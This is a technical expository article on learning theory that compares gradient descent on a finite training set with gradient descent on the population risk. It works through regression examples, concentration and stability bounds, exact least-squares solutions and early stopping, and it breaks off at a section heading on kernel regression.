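# When gradient descent on a finite dataset follows gradient descent on the population risk

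## The two training runs being compared

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. It starts with initial values for the model's adjustable numbers, the weights, and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the model's error fastest. In practice, that error is an average over a finite training set, such as fifty thousand labelled photographs. The goal is a small average error over all the photographs the model might be given, which is called the population risk. Nobody can compute the population risk exactly, but we can still study how gradient descent would behave if it used that average. This hypothetical run has no training set to memorise, and each sufficiently small step improves the model on new data. If the actual run stays close to the hypothetical one, it also does well on new data, however many weights the model has. Much recent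 theory about why large neural networks work on examples outside their training set relies on comparing these two runs.

### Risk and gradient in a one-weight example

A regression with a single weight is enough to fix the vocabulary. Let the input x be a standard normal random number (mean 0, variance 1), and let the label be y = 2x + ε, where ε is independent noise, also standard normal. The model has one weight w and predicts wx. The loss measures the error on one example, here the squared difference (wx − y)². The population risk is the expected loss over the whole distribution of examples:

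R(w) = E[(wx − y)²] = (w − 2)² + 1.

It is lowest at w = 2, and the 1 that remains there comes from noise in the labels, which no choice of w can remove. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, uses the other common name, expected risk. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n training examples. Suppose there are three, with (x, y) equal to (1, 3), (−1, −2) and (2, 5). Then

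R₃(w) = 2(w − 2.5)² + 1/6.

The noise pushed two of the labels up, so the empirical risk is lowest at 2.5. A model's training error is its empirical risk. Its test error is its average loss on examples held out of training, which estimates the population risk.

The gradient of the risk has one entry per weight, which is the slope of the risk with respect to that weight. A gradient step subtracts η times the gradient from w, where η is the step size. At w = 0 the population gradient, 2(w − 2), is −4, so a step with η = 0.1 moves the weight to 0.4. The empirical gradient, 4(w − 2.5), is −10, so the same step size moves the weight to 1. As η shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion, the path of the weight approaches a smooth curve. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies this limit, called gradient flow. The training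 time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. Starting from w = 0, the weight at time t is 2(1 − e^(−2t)) under the population flow and 2.5(1 − e^(−4t)) under the empirical flow. *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows* (2026) defines the same two flows for general models. Under regularity conditions, the population flow ends at a minimiser of the population risk, and the empirical flow ends at an estimate of that minimiser that depends on the sample.

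### Four procedures from one starting point

Gradient descent on the population risk, the population run for short, uses the gradient 2(w − 2) at every step. It requires knowing the data distribution, so it is possible only in theory or in simulations.

Fresh-sample SGD (stochastic gradient descent, also called one-pass or online SGD) comes close to gradient descent on the population risk using only data. At each step it draws a new example, updates the weight using the gradient of the loss on that example, and discards the example. In the regression, the single-example gradient is 2x(wx − y). At w = 0 its mean is −4, exactly the population gradient, but its standard deviation is 6, so many individual steps go the wrong way. The mean equals the population gradient because the new example is independent of everything that went into the current weight. Weissmann's notes write each update as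 a population gradient step plus a noise term whose expected value, given the past, is zero. This noise averages out when the step size η is small. Over a fixed training time t there are t/η steps, each adding noise with variance proportional to η², so the total variance is proportional to tη and vanishes as η shrinks. Averaging the gradient over a minibatch, a small group of fresh examples, also reduces the noise.

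Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over all n training examples at every step. Once the examples are fixed, nothing in the run is random. In the regression, it converges to 2.5.

Multi-pass SGD picks one of the n examples at each step, either at random or by going through a shuffled list repeatedly. One trip through the list is an epoch. Of the four procedures, this is the closest to ordinary practice. With random picks, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the empirical gradient, just as the fresh-sample SGD gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (2023) points out that, conditional on the data, multi-pass SGD is exactly fresh-sample SGD from a distribution that puts equal weight on each training example. With shuffling, each example is still new during the first epoch, so the procedure coincides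 with fresh-sample SGD until the list runs out, as *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) notes in a footnote.

The empirical run can be either full-batch gradient descent or multi-pass SGD. A fair comparison matches the initialization, step sizes and gradient noise, so full-batch descent should be compared with gradient descent on the population risk, and multi-pass SGD with fresh-sample SGD at the same batch size. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) make the second comparison in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They call multi-pass SGD the Real World and fresh-sample SGD the Ideal World, and the two differ only in whether minibatches reuse examples.

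Reuse matters because it makes the weights depend on the examples. Suppose the full-batch run has reached w = 2.5. The average gradient on its three examples is now zero, so it stops. On a fresh example the expected gradient is 2(2.5 − 2) = 1, which would push the weight back towards 2. The training error is 1/6, while the population risk is 1.25. The three examples are a random sample, so for any weight chosen before looking at them, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the population risk. With more examples the estimate is also accurate. For a fixed classifier and 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the training error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. Neither guarantee covers w = 2.5, because that weight was computed from the examples.

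The weight's dependence on the sample builds up step by step. At w = 0, these particular examples give a gradient of −10, but over many random draws of n examples the empirical gradient there averages −4, the correct value. After one step the weight depends on the sample, and the empirical gradient at the new weight is off by 16η/n on average, which is tiny when n is large. Gradient concentration bounds, which limit how far the empirical gradient can be from the population gradient, are used to study whether such errors stay tiny over thousands of steps and millions of weights.

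### What it means for the runs to agree

Papers on this subject use "close" in at least four senses. The two runs may have nearly the same weights, nearly the same predictions on a typical new input, or nearly the same test risk, so that they perform about equally well on average. In the fourth sense, the empirical run has a small generalisation gap, which is the difference between its test error and its training error.

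Close weights usually give close functions, and close functions give close test risk, but neither converse holds. In the regression, w = 1.9 and w = 2.1 have the same population risk, 1.01, but predict differently for every input except zero. The comparison also depends on how one scores the test examples. Nakkiran and colleagues compare classifiers by soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and say that the two models need not be close in other respects.

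The generalisation gap compares one model's scores on two sets of examples and, unlike the other quantities, does not involve the population run. The gap between the runs is the test error of the empirical run minus that of the population run after the same number of steps. Nakkiran and colleagues call this second gap the bootstrap error, and write test error as the sum of this gap and the test error of the Ideal World. A small extension of the regression shows how much the two gaps can differ.

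This example keeps the label y = 2x + ε but uses 100 training examples instead of three and gives the model a very large number of extra inputs unrelated to the label. The extra inputs are normal noise, scaled so that their variances add up to 1. Each has its own weight, and all the model's weights start at zero. The model is now overparameterised, meaning it has enough weights to fit any 100 labels exactly. A model that fits the training labels exactly, including their noise, interpolates the data. The results below show where the two gradient flows end up as the number of extra inputs grows without limit.

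| After long training | Population run | Empirical run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on x | 2 | about 2, give or take 0.1 |
| Length of the vector of extra weights | 0 | about 10 |
| Training error | about 1 | 0 |
| Test error | 1 | about 1.01 |

The generalisation gap of the empirical run is about 1.01, as large as the noise, while the gap between the runs is about 0.01. The population run leaves the extra weights at zero because the label does not depend on the extra inputs, whereas the empirical run uses those weights to store the noise in its training examples. There are so many extra inputs that their values in any two examples form nearly perpendicular vectors, so each training example has its own direction in which its noise can be stored. A new example is nearly perpendicular to all of those directions, so the stored noise barely affects its prediction, and the two runs make nearly the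 same predictions on new examples even though their weights are far apart.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) analyses this "junk features" problem in general. Gradient descent from the origin finds the interpolating solution with the smallest weights. The paper shows that the expected test error of this solution tends to the noise level as first the number of junk features and then n go to infinity, provided the total junk variance grows more slowly than n.

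In the example, the model has by t = 3 essentially learned the weight on x, which is all there is to learn. The training error on the noise falls roughly like e^(−0.04t) and gets near zero only at about t = 100. The generalisation gap therefore opens long after t = 3, and when the runs "separate" depends on which of the four senses of the word one uses.

How far the two runs diverge depends heavily on the linear problem chosen. Nakkiran and colleagues train a linear model on inputs with 1,000 coordinates, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.1. When the label is the first coordinate and there are 20 training examples, the population run ends up much better than the empirical run. When the label is the sign of that coordinate and there are 100 examples, the gap between the runs stays small as the generalisation gap grows. A small generalisation gap doesn't guarantee that the runs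 are close either, because an empirical run that has barely begun to learn has nearly equal training and test error, however much the population run has learned.

### Hidden directions and wide networks

Linear models cannot show everything, because their inputs are fixed in advance. Neural networks can build new features during training, and theorists need a data model in which this matters but which they can still analyse. The usual choice is the single-index model:

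y = φ(u · x) + ε.

The input x now has d coordinates, u is a hidden unit vector, u · x is the projection of x on u, and φ is a function of one variable. The learner has to find u. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, treat this single-index model as the simplest case of a family in which the label's expected value depends on a few such projections, and trace it back decades in statistics. The junk-feature regression is also a single-index model, with φ(z) = 2z and u pointing along the one useful input.

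The standard network for studying such data has two layers and m neurons:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ s(wᵢ · x).

Neuron i projects the input onto its weight vector wᵢ, applies a fixed nonlinear activation s, and contributes to the output with weight aᵢ. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) train this network by gradient flow on the empirical risk. They keep each wᵢ at length one, start it in a random direction, and give every aᵢ the same initial value. They measure overparameterisation by n/(md), the number of examples divided by the number of first-layer weights. With d = 100, m = 100 and n = 1,000, this ratio is 0.1, or ten weights per example.

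The initial size of the aᵢ affects how far the wᵢ must move to change the output. Suppose that every wᵢ moves a distance δ in a helpful direction. Each neuron's contribution then changes by roughly aᵢδ/m, and the m neurons together change the output by about aδ, where a is the common size of the aᵢ. If a is of order √m, the output changes by order one when δ is only about 1/√m, which is 0.01 for ten thousand neurons. Over such a short distance the activation is almost a straight line, so the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights, with features fixed by the random initialization. In this lazy regime, the network acts as a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

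If a is of order one, the wᵢ have to move a distance of order one before the output changes appreciably. In this mean-field regime, the neurons can turn towards u, so the network learns features. Some papers absorb the factor 1/m into the output weights, which are then of order 1/√m for lazy training and 1/m for mean-field training. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) uses that convention and says that theorists first proposed the mean-field scaling to escape the lazy regime. Both labels describe how training starts, since the aᵢ are weights too and can grow during training.

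With noisy labels, the two runs generally cannot agree forever. In the one-weight regression, they finish at 2 and 2.5. The departure time is when the empirical run stops being close to the population run. Montanari and Urbani pose as an open question whether overfitting starts earlier or later as the network grows. Larger networks might depart sooner because they have more room to memorise. The departure time could also depend on the number of examples, the input dimension, the label noise and the initial size of the aᵢ.

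## General bounds from gradient concentration

The most direct way to bound the distance between the two runs is to follow it from one step to the next. Let wₖ be the weights of the population run after k steps of size η, and vₖ the weights of the empirical run, with both runs starting from the same point. Write R for the population risk, Rₙ for the empirical risk and ∇ for the gradient. Subtracting one update from the other gives

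vₖ₊₁ − wₖ₊₁ = (vₖ − wₖ) − η(∇R(vₖ) − ∇R(wₖ)) − η(∇Rₙ(vₖ) − ∇R(vₖ)).

The middle term appears because the two runs are at different weights, where the population gradient differs. The last term contains the gradient error, ∇Rₙ − ∇R, which comes from using n examples instead of the whole distribution.

Suppose that the gradient error is never longer than Δ at the points the empirical run visits. Suppose also that the population gradient is L-Lipschitz, which means that between any two points it changes by at most L times their distance. The distance Dₖ between the runs then satisfies

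Dₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL)Dₖ + ηΔ.

Each step adds at most ηΔ of new distance and stretches the existing distance by a factor of at most 1 + ηL. Since D₀ = 0, adding up the stretched contributions gives

Dₖ ≤ (Δ/L)((1 + ηL)^k − 1).

For small steps this is about (Δ/L)(exp(Lt) − 1), where t = kη is the training time. An error made early can therefore grow exponentially.

### How the shape of the risk changes the growth

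The stretch factor 1 + ηL is a worst case, and it can be smaller when the risk is convex. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) collects the standard factors. If the risk is convex and η is at most 2/L, a gradient step never moves two points further apart, so the factor is 1 and the bound becomes Dₖ ≤ ηkΔ = tΔ. If the risk is strongly convex, with curvature at least μ in every direction, and η is at most 1/L, each step multiplies the distance between two points by at most 1 − ημ. This shrinking limits how much error accumulates, so Dₖ never exceeds Δ/μ, however long training lasts.

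For example, for a model with d = 1,000 weights and n = 100,000 training examples, a standard estimate of Δ is √(d/n) = 0.1, with constants set to one. With L = 1, and μ = 0.5 in the strongly convex case, the bounds are as follows.

| Population risk | Bound for small steps | At t = 1 | At t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, any shape | (Δ/L)(exp(Lt) − 1) | 0.17 | 14.7 |
| Convex | tΔ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
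| Strongly convex | (Δ/μ)(1 − exp(−μt)) | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The one-weight regression from the previous section falls in the strongly convex case. Its gradient error is 4(w − 2.5) − 2(w − 2) = 2w − 6, which has size 6 at the start and size 1 where the empirical run stops. The population risk has curvature 2, so the bound is 6/2 = 3. Under gradient flow, the true distance peaks at 0.9 and settles at 0.5, which is exactly the gradient error at the stopping point divided by the curvature. The bound is loose mostly because it uses the largest error on the path for every step.

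The derivation above measures the gradient error on the empirical path and the curvature on the population risk. For gradient flow, *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows* instead uses the largest gradient error on the population path, Δ, and a lower bound on the curvature of the empirical risk, λ. The distance at time t is then at most tΔ·exp(λ⁻t), where λ⁻ is −λ when λ is negative and zero otherwise. Only downward curvature produces exponential growth, so when a steep risk curves downward only slightly, this bound is much smaller than one based on the Lipschitz constant. With Δ = 0.1 and t = 5 as before, and curvature never below −0.1, the integral from which the paper derives its formula gives 0.65 instead of 14.7.

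Measuring the error on the population path also has a statistical advantage, because that path does not depend on the sample. The same paper proves that, under regularity conditions, √n times the gap between the flows converges to a Gaussian process over all of training, from time zero to infinity. The conditions include exponential convergence of the population flow and, from some time onwards, positive curvature in every direction along it. The result also assumes that the model stays fixed as n grows. Large networks with many flat directions violate these conditions.

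For a fixed training time, the exponential factor is a constant, so enough data can overcome it. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) uses the recursion in this way for a two-parameter attention model. The proof bounds the gradient error only inside a bounded region, so it must also show that the empirical weights stay there. If they left, they would at that moment be further from the population weights than the tracking bound allows, which is a contradiction. Once the empirical weights are near their target, the proof stops comparing the two paths and uses estimates adapted to the remaining distance.

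### Where the gradient error comes from

The gradient error is easy to bound at a single point chosen in advance, because the empirical gradient there is an average of n independent vectors whose mean is the population gradient. In the one-weight regression, the single-example gradient at w = 0 has standard deviation 6, so the average over 10,000 examples has standard deviation 0.06. For any number of weights, if no single-example gradient is longer than G, the typical error is at most G/√n.

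This argument covers only the starting point of training, because every later weight vector depends on the examples, as in the one-weight run that stopped at 2.5. The usual remedy, called uniform convergence, is to bound the error at every point of a region at once, so that the bound holds wherever the run goes within it.

A covering argument does this with a finite grid, chosen so that every weight vector in the region lies within a small distance r of a grid point. At each grid point, the probability of an error above Δ falls roughly like exp(−nΔ²). A grid in d dimensions needs about (1/r)^d points, so the probability that the error exceeds Δ at any of them is at most about (1/r)^d·exp(−nΔ²). This is small once nΔ² exceeds d·log(1/r), which makes Δ about √(d·log(1/r)/n). Between grid points, smoothness limits how much either gradient can change. With 1,000 weights and r = 0.01, the grid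 has 10^2000 points, but the logarithm of that number is only about 4,600. With 100,000 examples, Δ is then about 0.21, and dropping the log(1/r) factor gives the 0.1 used above.

In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016), Mei, Bai and Montanari prove uniform convergence of this kind for both gradients and Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives. Their results apply once the examples outnumber the weights, up to logarithmic factors. Because the Hessians agree, the empirical risk also has valleys and saddle points that match those of the population risk. For several problems, including robust regression and a Gaussian mixture model, this match determines where descent algorithms converge.

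Such results do not cover overparameterised models. With a million weights and 100,000 examples, √(d/n) is 3.2, and the general bound is already 5.4 at t = 1.

### Replacing the number of weights by their size

A large model can still have a small gradient error if its inputs and weights are short vectors. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018) prove bounds of this kind in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*. They multiply each example's gradient by a random sign, plus or minus one, and measure how long the sum can be if the weights are chosen after the signs. This length divided by n controls the gradient error over the whole region. The length is large when the model is flexible enough to match random noise.

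For a loss that depends on the weights only through w · x, each example's gradient is a number times its input x. A chain rule in the paper splits the signed sum of gradients into a part for the numbers and a part for the inputs. The input part adds n vectors of length at most 1 with random signs, so its length is at most about √n in any dimension. If the loss is smooth, the number multiplying x changes slowly with w, and its part also grows like √n. Dividing by n leaves an error of order 1/√n. With constants set to one and 100,000 examples, that is 0.003 instead of 0.1.

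The bounds can still depend on the dimension through the norms of the inputs. A standard normal input with d coordinates has length about √d, so the assumption that inputs have length 1 excludes it. The assumption suits data whose variance is concentrated in a few directions or whose total variance stays fixed as d grows, like the extra inputs in the junk-features regression.

Smoothness matters too. Foster and colleagues consider a single ReLU, max(s, 0), with loss max(−y(w · x), 0), where the labels y are plus or minus one and the inputs and weights have length at most 1. A misclassified example contributes −yx to the gradient, and a correctly classified one contributes nothing, so a tiny change in w can switch an example's whole contribution on or off. In d dimensions, one can choose about d examples so that each on-off pattern occurs for some w. Choosing w after seeing the signs can then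 keep only the examples whose contributions add up. They prove that for some inputs the signed sum divided by n is at least of order √(d/n), until it reaches a constant, so no dimension-free bound can hold over the whole region.

A margin assumption avoids this obstacle by restricting attention to weights for which few training inputs lie near the switching boundary. If, for every γ, at most a fraction √γ of the inputs have a cosine with w smaller than γ in absolute value, the error is of order n^(−1/12) in any dimension. That rate is very slow. With constants dropped, it is 0.38 for 100,000 examples, which is smaller than √(d/n) only above about 15,000 weights. The lower bound is also a worst case over all weights in the region, and gradient descent may never reach the weights that attain it.

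Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, handle kinks by smoothing both risks before comparing them. The gradients of the smoothed risks differ by at most about √(d/n) throughout a ball. For losses that depend only on a linear prediction, the difference is of order n^(−1/4), regardless of dimension. The unsmoothed gradients may still differ greatly at individual points. The result is therefore useful for judging where training stops, but it does not give the Δ used in the step-by-step recursion.

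### Bounding the final risk without following the path

When the distance bound grows exponentially, it can be better to ask only whether the empirical run ends at a good place. Foster and colleagues do this with a condition called gradient domination, which requires constants c and α, with α between 1 and 2, such that for every w in the region

R(w) − min R ≤ c‖∇R(w)‖^α.

Under this condition, every point with zero population gradient is a global minimum, even if the risk is not convex. In the one-weight regression, the condition holds with equality for c = 1/4 and α = 2. For example, at w = 2.5 the population gradient is 1 and the excess risk is 0.25.

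Suppose training stops at weights v where the empirical gradient is small. The norm of the population gradient at v is at most the norm of the empirical gradient plus the gradient error, and gradient domination converts this into a bound on the excess risk. The bound holds for any algorithm that finds such a point, however many passes it makes over the data, and only the population risk needs to satisfy gradient domination. The paper verifies this condition for two non-convex problems, robust regression and regression with a squared loss on a logistic output. With constants set to one, each problem needs the smaller of 10,000 and 100d examples to reach excess risk 0.01.

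Those constants can be very large. For the logistic output, the guarantee depends on a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve. If the weights have length at most B and the inputs have length at most R, this bound can be as small as exp(−BR), which is about 0.00005 when BR = 10. The analysis also assumes that the model can represent the true expected label. The guarantee covers only the excess risk at the stopping point, so gradient descent on the population risk could have taken a different path.

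Stankewitz, Mücke and Rosasco (2021), in *From inexact optimization to learning via gradient concentration*, keep the step-by-step structure but follow the risk instead of the distance between runs. They write the empirical update as

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − η(∇R(vₖ) + eₖ),

where eₖ is the gradient error at vₖ. Empirical gradient descent is then inexact gradient descent on the population risk, and optimisation theory already has tools for inexact gradients. For linear models with smooth convex losses, they bound the excess risk of the average of the first k weight vectors by two terms. One is ‖v₀ − w*‖²/(2t), where w* minimises the population risk, and it falls as training continues. The other is the average over the steps of the product of the gradient error and the distance to w*.

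The second term requires the path to stay bounded, which gradient concentration also ensures. As long as all weights so far lie in a ball around the origin, the gradient errors are small, so the next weight vector cannot move far enough to leave the ball. This induction works while the training time is at most a constant times √n. Stopping at about that time gives an excess risk of order 1/√n with no explicit dependence on dimension, which matches the best known bounds for training with an explicit penalty on large weights.

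The paper gives all its constants, so we can calculate how pessimistic the guarantee is. With inputs of length at most 1, a target of length 1, loss constants equal to 1, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gradient error bound is about 0.8 and the longest training time the theorem allows is 0.42. The resulting bound on the excess risk is about 6. Under these assumptions, an untrained model with all weights at zero has excess risk at most 1, and the theorem's bound falls below 1 only above roughly 3.5 million examples. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how the risk scales with n than about the risk on a dataset of ordinary size.

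### Errors that shrink as training succeeds

A constant Δ leaves a floor. In the strongly convex case the distance bound stops at Δ/μ because the gradient error remains after the run has nearly reached its target. The error can behave better than this, and linear regression shows when. If y = w* · x + ε, the gradient error is

∇Rₙ(w) − ∇R(w) = 2(Σ̂ − Σ)(w − w*) − (2/n)Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ,

where Σ is the expected value of the matrix xxᵀ and Σ̂ is its average over the examples. The first part is proportional to the distance from w*, and the second comes from label noise and does not depend on w. In the one-weight regression the parts are 2(w − 2) and −2. With noiseless labels the second would vanish, and the empirical run would end at 2 as the population run does.

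Suppose the risk is μ-strongly convex and the gradient error is at most ρ times the distance to w*. Each step multiplies that distance by at most 1 − ημ + ηρ, so if ρ is smaller than μ, the run converges to w* exactly. For μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, a starting distance of 1 falls to about 0.0003 by t = 20, whereas a constant gradient error of 0.1 guarantees only a distance of 0.2.

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, prove an error bound of this kind for a small nonlinear network. Two ReLU neurons learn the linear function a · x from Gaussian inputs. The network can represent this function exactly, because a · x = ReLU(a · x) − ReLU(−a · x). Training adjusts both layers, using the same dataset at every step. The paper first shows that averages of xxᵀ over the examples that activate both of two neurons are close to their expected values, for all pairs of neuron directions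 at once. It uses this to bound each neuron's gradient error by δ times the network's current distance from the solution, times that neuron's output weight, once n is at least of order d·log²(1/δ)/δ². With a number of examples proportional to d and a small random initialization, training converges to the solution at a geometric rate.

This is compatible with the lower bound for a single ReLU, which rules out a dimension-free guarantee but not one with n proportional to d. The setting is also favourable because the labels contain no noise, the network has about 2d weights and is not overparameterised, and the two output weights start with opposite signs. In the paper's simulations on the population loss, runs whose output weights start with the same sign get stuck.

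The analysis of the EM algorithm involves both kinds of error. EM fits models with unobserved variables, such as a mixture of two clusters without cluster labels, by alternately estimating the hidden variables and updating the parameters. In *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014) first study EM with infinite data, treating its updates as perturbed ascent on the likelihood. From a suitable start, these updates converge to the maximiser, so the perturbation must fade as they approach it. For finite samples, the guarantee is that relatively few steps lead to an estimate within statistical error of the maximum-likelihood estimate. The sampling error does not fade, and it determines the final accuracy.

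### Swapping one example

Algorithmic stability compares two empirical runs. Hardt and colleagues take two training sets that differ in a single example and run SGD on both with the same random choices. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of datasets and every test example, the expected losses of the two trained models differ by at most ε.

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any example. Stability limits the generalisation gap. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the new model's expected loss on the fresh example is a training error, because that example is now in its training set. The original model's expected loss on the same example is a test error. Stability makes these two losses nearly equal, so the expected training and test errors are nearly equal.

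The proof uses the recursion for the distance between runs, with a much smaller source of error. The two runs use different examples only when SGD picks the swapped one, which happens with probability 1/n at each step. If every gradient has length at most G and the loss is smooth and convex, then ε ≤ 2G²t/n. For G = 1, t = 5 and 100,000 examples, ε is at most 0.0001. If the loss is also μ-strongly convex, a version of SGD that keeps the weights in a bounded set satisfies ε ≤ 2G²/(μn) for any training time.

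For non-convex losses, the proof also uses the delay before the runs sample the swapped example. The chance that they sample it in the first k steps is at most k/n, so the runs usually stay identical for a long time. If the step size shrinks like 1/k, the steps are already small when the runs first differ. With a loss between 0 and 1, and with both Lipschitz constants and the step-size constant equal to 1, ten passes over 100,000 examples give ε of about 0.03. For the same step sizes and Δ = 0.1, the recursion for the distance between the empirical and population runs gives a bound of 100,000. The million step sizes add up to a training time of only about 14, so the result applies to a very cautious schedule.

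*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this type of guarantee to updates that carry over part of the previous step. Retraining with one example removed also helps in proofs about the path itself. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) uses these leave-one-out runs to handle how the weights depend on the data.

ε bounds only the generalisation gap, so its size does not show whether the empirical and population runs are close. In the junk-features regression, any valid ε must be at least 1.01, although the test errors of the two runs differ by only 0.01.

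### Large bounds and close runs

The junk-features regression is also a check on the distance bound. Once the weight on x is learned, the empirical gradient on the 100 examples moves the extra weights at a speed of about (2/100)√100 = 0.2, while the population gradient leaves them at zero. This speed decays like exp(−0.02t) as the network fits the noise. The distance between the runs is about 0.6 at t = 3 and approaches 0.2/0.02 = 10. The convex bound, which allows the distance to grow by Δ per unit of time, is therefore nearly exact at first.

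Even the exact distance between two runs' weights can be a misleading guide to test error. The runs' predictions would differ by 10 on an input of length 1 pointing along the difference between their weights, but they are nearly the same on typical new inputs. Bounds that convert weight distance into risk through a Lipschitz constant must allow for the worst input, so they are large even when almost no loss occurs.

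The value 14.7 at t = 5 is only an upper bound on the distance between the two runs, and the true distance could be 0.01. Proofs for particular nonlinear models couple the runs more carefully and avoid the exponential factor. Proving that reusing data hurts requires a lower bound on the error of the empirical run for a specific problem. Such bounds are known for full-batch gradient descent.

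## Exactly solved cases: linear and kernel regression

In linear least squares both runs have exact solutions, so we can compute the distance between them instead of bounding it. Let the label be y = w* · x + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ² and does not depend on x, and let both runs start from zero weights. Under gradient flow, the population weights follow

dw/dt = −2Σ(w − w*),

where Σ, the population covariance, is the expected value of xxᵀ. This equation splits into separate equations along the eigenvectors of Σ. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the population run has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−2λt) of the target by time t, so it learns high-variance directions first.

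The empirical run obeys the same equation with the sample covariance Σ̂, the average of xxᵀ over the training examples, and with a constant extra term from the label noise. In a direction where Σ̂ has eigenvalue s, the weight at time t is

(1 − exp(−2st)) · (c + σg/√(ns)),

where c is the target's component in that direction and g is a standard normal random number. The runs can therefore differ for two reasons: the speeds 2s may not match the speeds 2λ, and the label noise shifts the point that the empirical run approaches.

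### How many examples the runs need to agree

Suppose every input coordinate is an independent standard normal and w* has length 1. All eigenvalues of Σ equal 1, so the population run learns every direction at the same speed. Its excess risk, the amount by which the test risk exceeds the noise level, falls from 1 as exp(−4t). The eigenvalues of Σ̂ spread out around 1. When n and d are large, the non-zero ones lie between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))² by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices.

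With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, d/n is 0.01 and the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.81 to 1.21. The empirical run learns its slowest direction 19% more slowly than the population run does, and its fastest direction 21% more quickly. The fractions learned by the two runs never differ by more than 8 percentage points in any direction. Without label noise, their excess risks never differ by more than about 0.003, and both runs end at w*.

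With 400 weights and 100 examples, d/n is 4. The 100 training inputs span only 100 directions, so Σ̂ has eigenvalue zero in the remaining 300, and the empirical run never moves along them. In the 100 spanned directions, the eigenvalues lie between 1 and 9, so the empirical run learns those at least as fast as the population run. But these directions contain, on average, only a quarter of the squared length of w*, so even without label noise, the empirical run's excess risk levels off at 75% of its initial value, while the population run's goes to zero.

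Label noise adds excess risk in every direction that the run learns. By the formula above, it adds σ²/(ns) in a direction that the run fits completely. The sum over the directions is about 0.01σ² for d/n = 0.01 and σ²/3 for d/n = 4. The table gives the excess risk over time, with σ² = 1 in the noisy cases.

| Excess risk | t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | After long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population run | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0 |
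| Empirical run, d/n = 0.01, no noise | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Empirical run, d/n = 0.01, noisy labels | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Empirical run, d/n = 4, no noise | 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Empirical run, d/n = 4, noisy labels | 1 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

### Early stopping

In the last row of the table, the excess risk falls to 0.88 and then climbs to 1.08, which is worse than not training at all. This happens because gradient descent fits the directions with large s first, where noise adds little to the risk since σ²/(ns) is small. It fits those with small s last, where noise adds the most. Stopping early keeps most of the large-s directions and leaves out most of the small-s ones.

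The best stopping time here is a little under t = 0.1. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, does almost the same thing by shrinking the weights along each direction according to its s. With the best penalty, it also reaches an excess risk of 0.88. Neither method can recover the 75% of the excess risk that comes from directions missing from the data. With d/n = 0.01, stopping at the best time, around t = 2.4, lowers the final excess risk only from 0.0101 to 0.0100.

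The ideal stopping time depends on the noise level and the target, which are unknown in practice. In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (2007), Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto study how to choose it for kernel methods. In *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression* (2014), Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu derive a stopping rule that uses only the data. Gradient descent on the population risk needs no stopping rule, because more training never raises that risk.

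### Why one Deep Bootstrap simulation keeps the runs closer

The least-squares solution also explains Nakkiran and colleagues' two linear simulations from the first section. In both, ten input coordinates have variance 1 and the other 990 have variance 0.1. The finite-data and population runs separate when the label is the first coordinate and n is 20, and stay closer when the label is the sign of that coordinate and n is 100. Nakkiran and colleagues call the first problem well specified, because a linear model can represent the label exactly, and the second misspecified. They don't derive why the gaps differ.

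The 990 low-variance coordinates are like the junk features in the first section, because the run can use them to fit each training label almost separately. It does this with a strength of about 99, their total variance. All n examples push the weight on the first coordinate in the same direction, with a strength of about n. When the training error reaches zero, that weight has covered roughly n/(n + 99) of the distance to its best value, which is about 17% for n = 20 and 50% for n = 100. In the junk-features regression, the fraction was 99% because the extra variance was only 1 and n was 100.

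We can separate the effect of the labels from that of n by computing the final test error for all four combinations of the two. The calculation uses the standard large-sample formula for the smallest interpolating weights and treats the part of the sign label that no linear model can fit as independent noise.

| Label | n | Population run | Empirical run | Gap between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
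| First coordinate | 20 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| First coordinate | 100 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sign of first coordinate | 20 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Sign of first coordinate | 100 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Most of the difference between the two published simulations comes from the number of examples. The sign label also contributes, because a linear model cannot get below an error of 0.36 on it, which limits how far the population run's error can fall below that of the finite-dataset run. By this estimate, the gap between the two runs in the second simulation is still 0.22 at the end, which is far from zero, though small compared with the generalisation gap of 0.58.

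### The three stages of kernel regression

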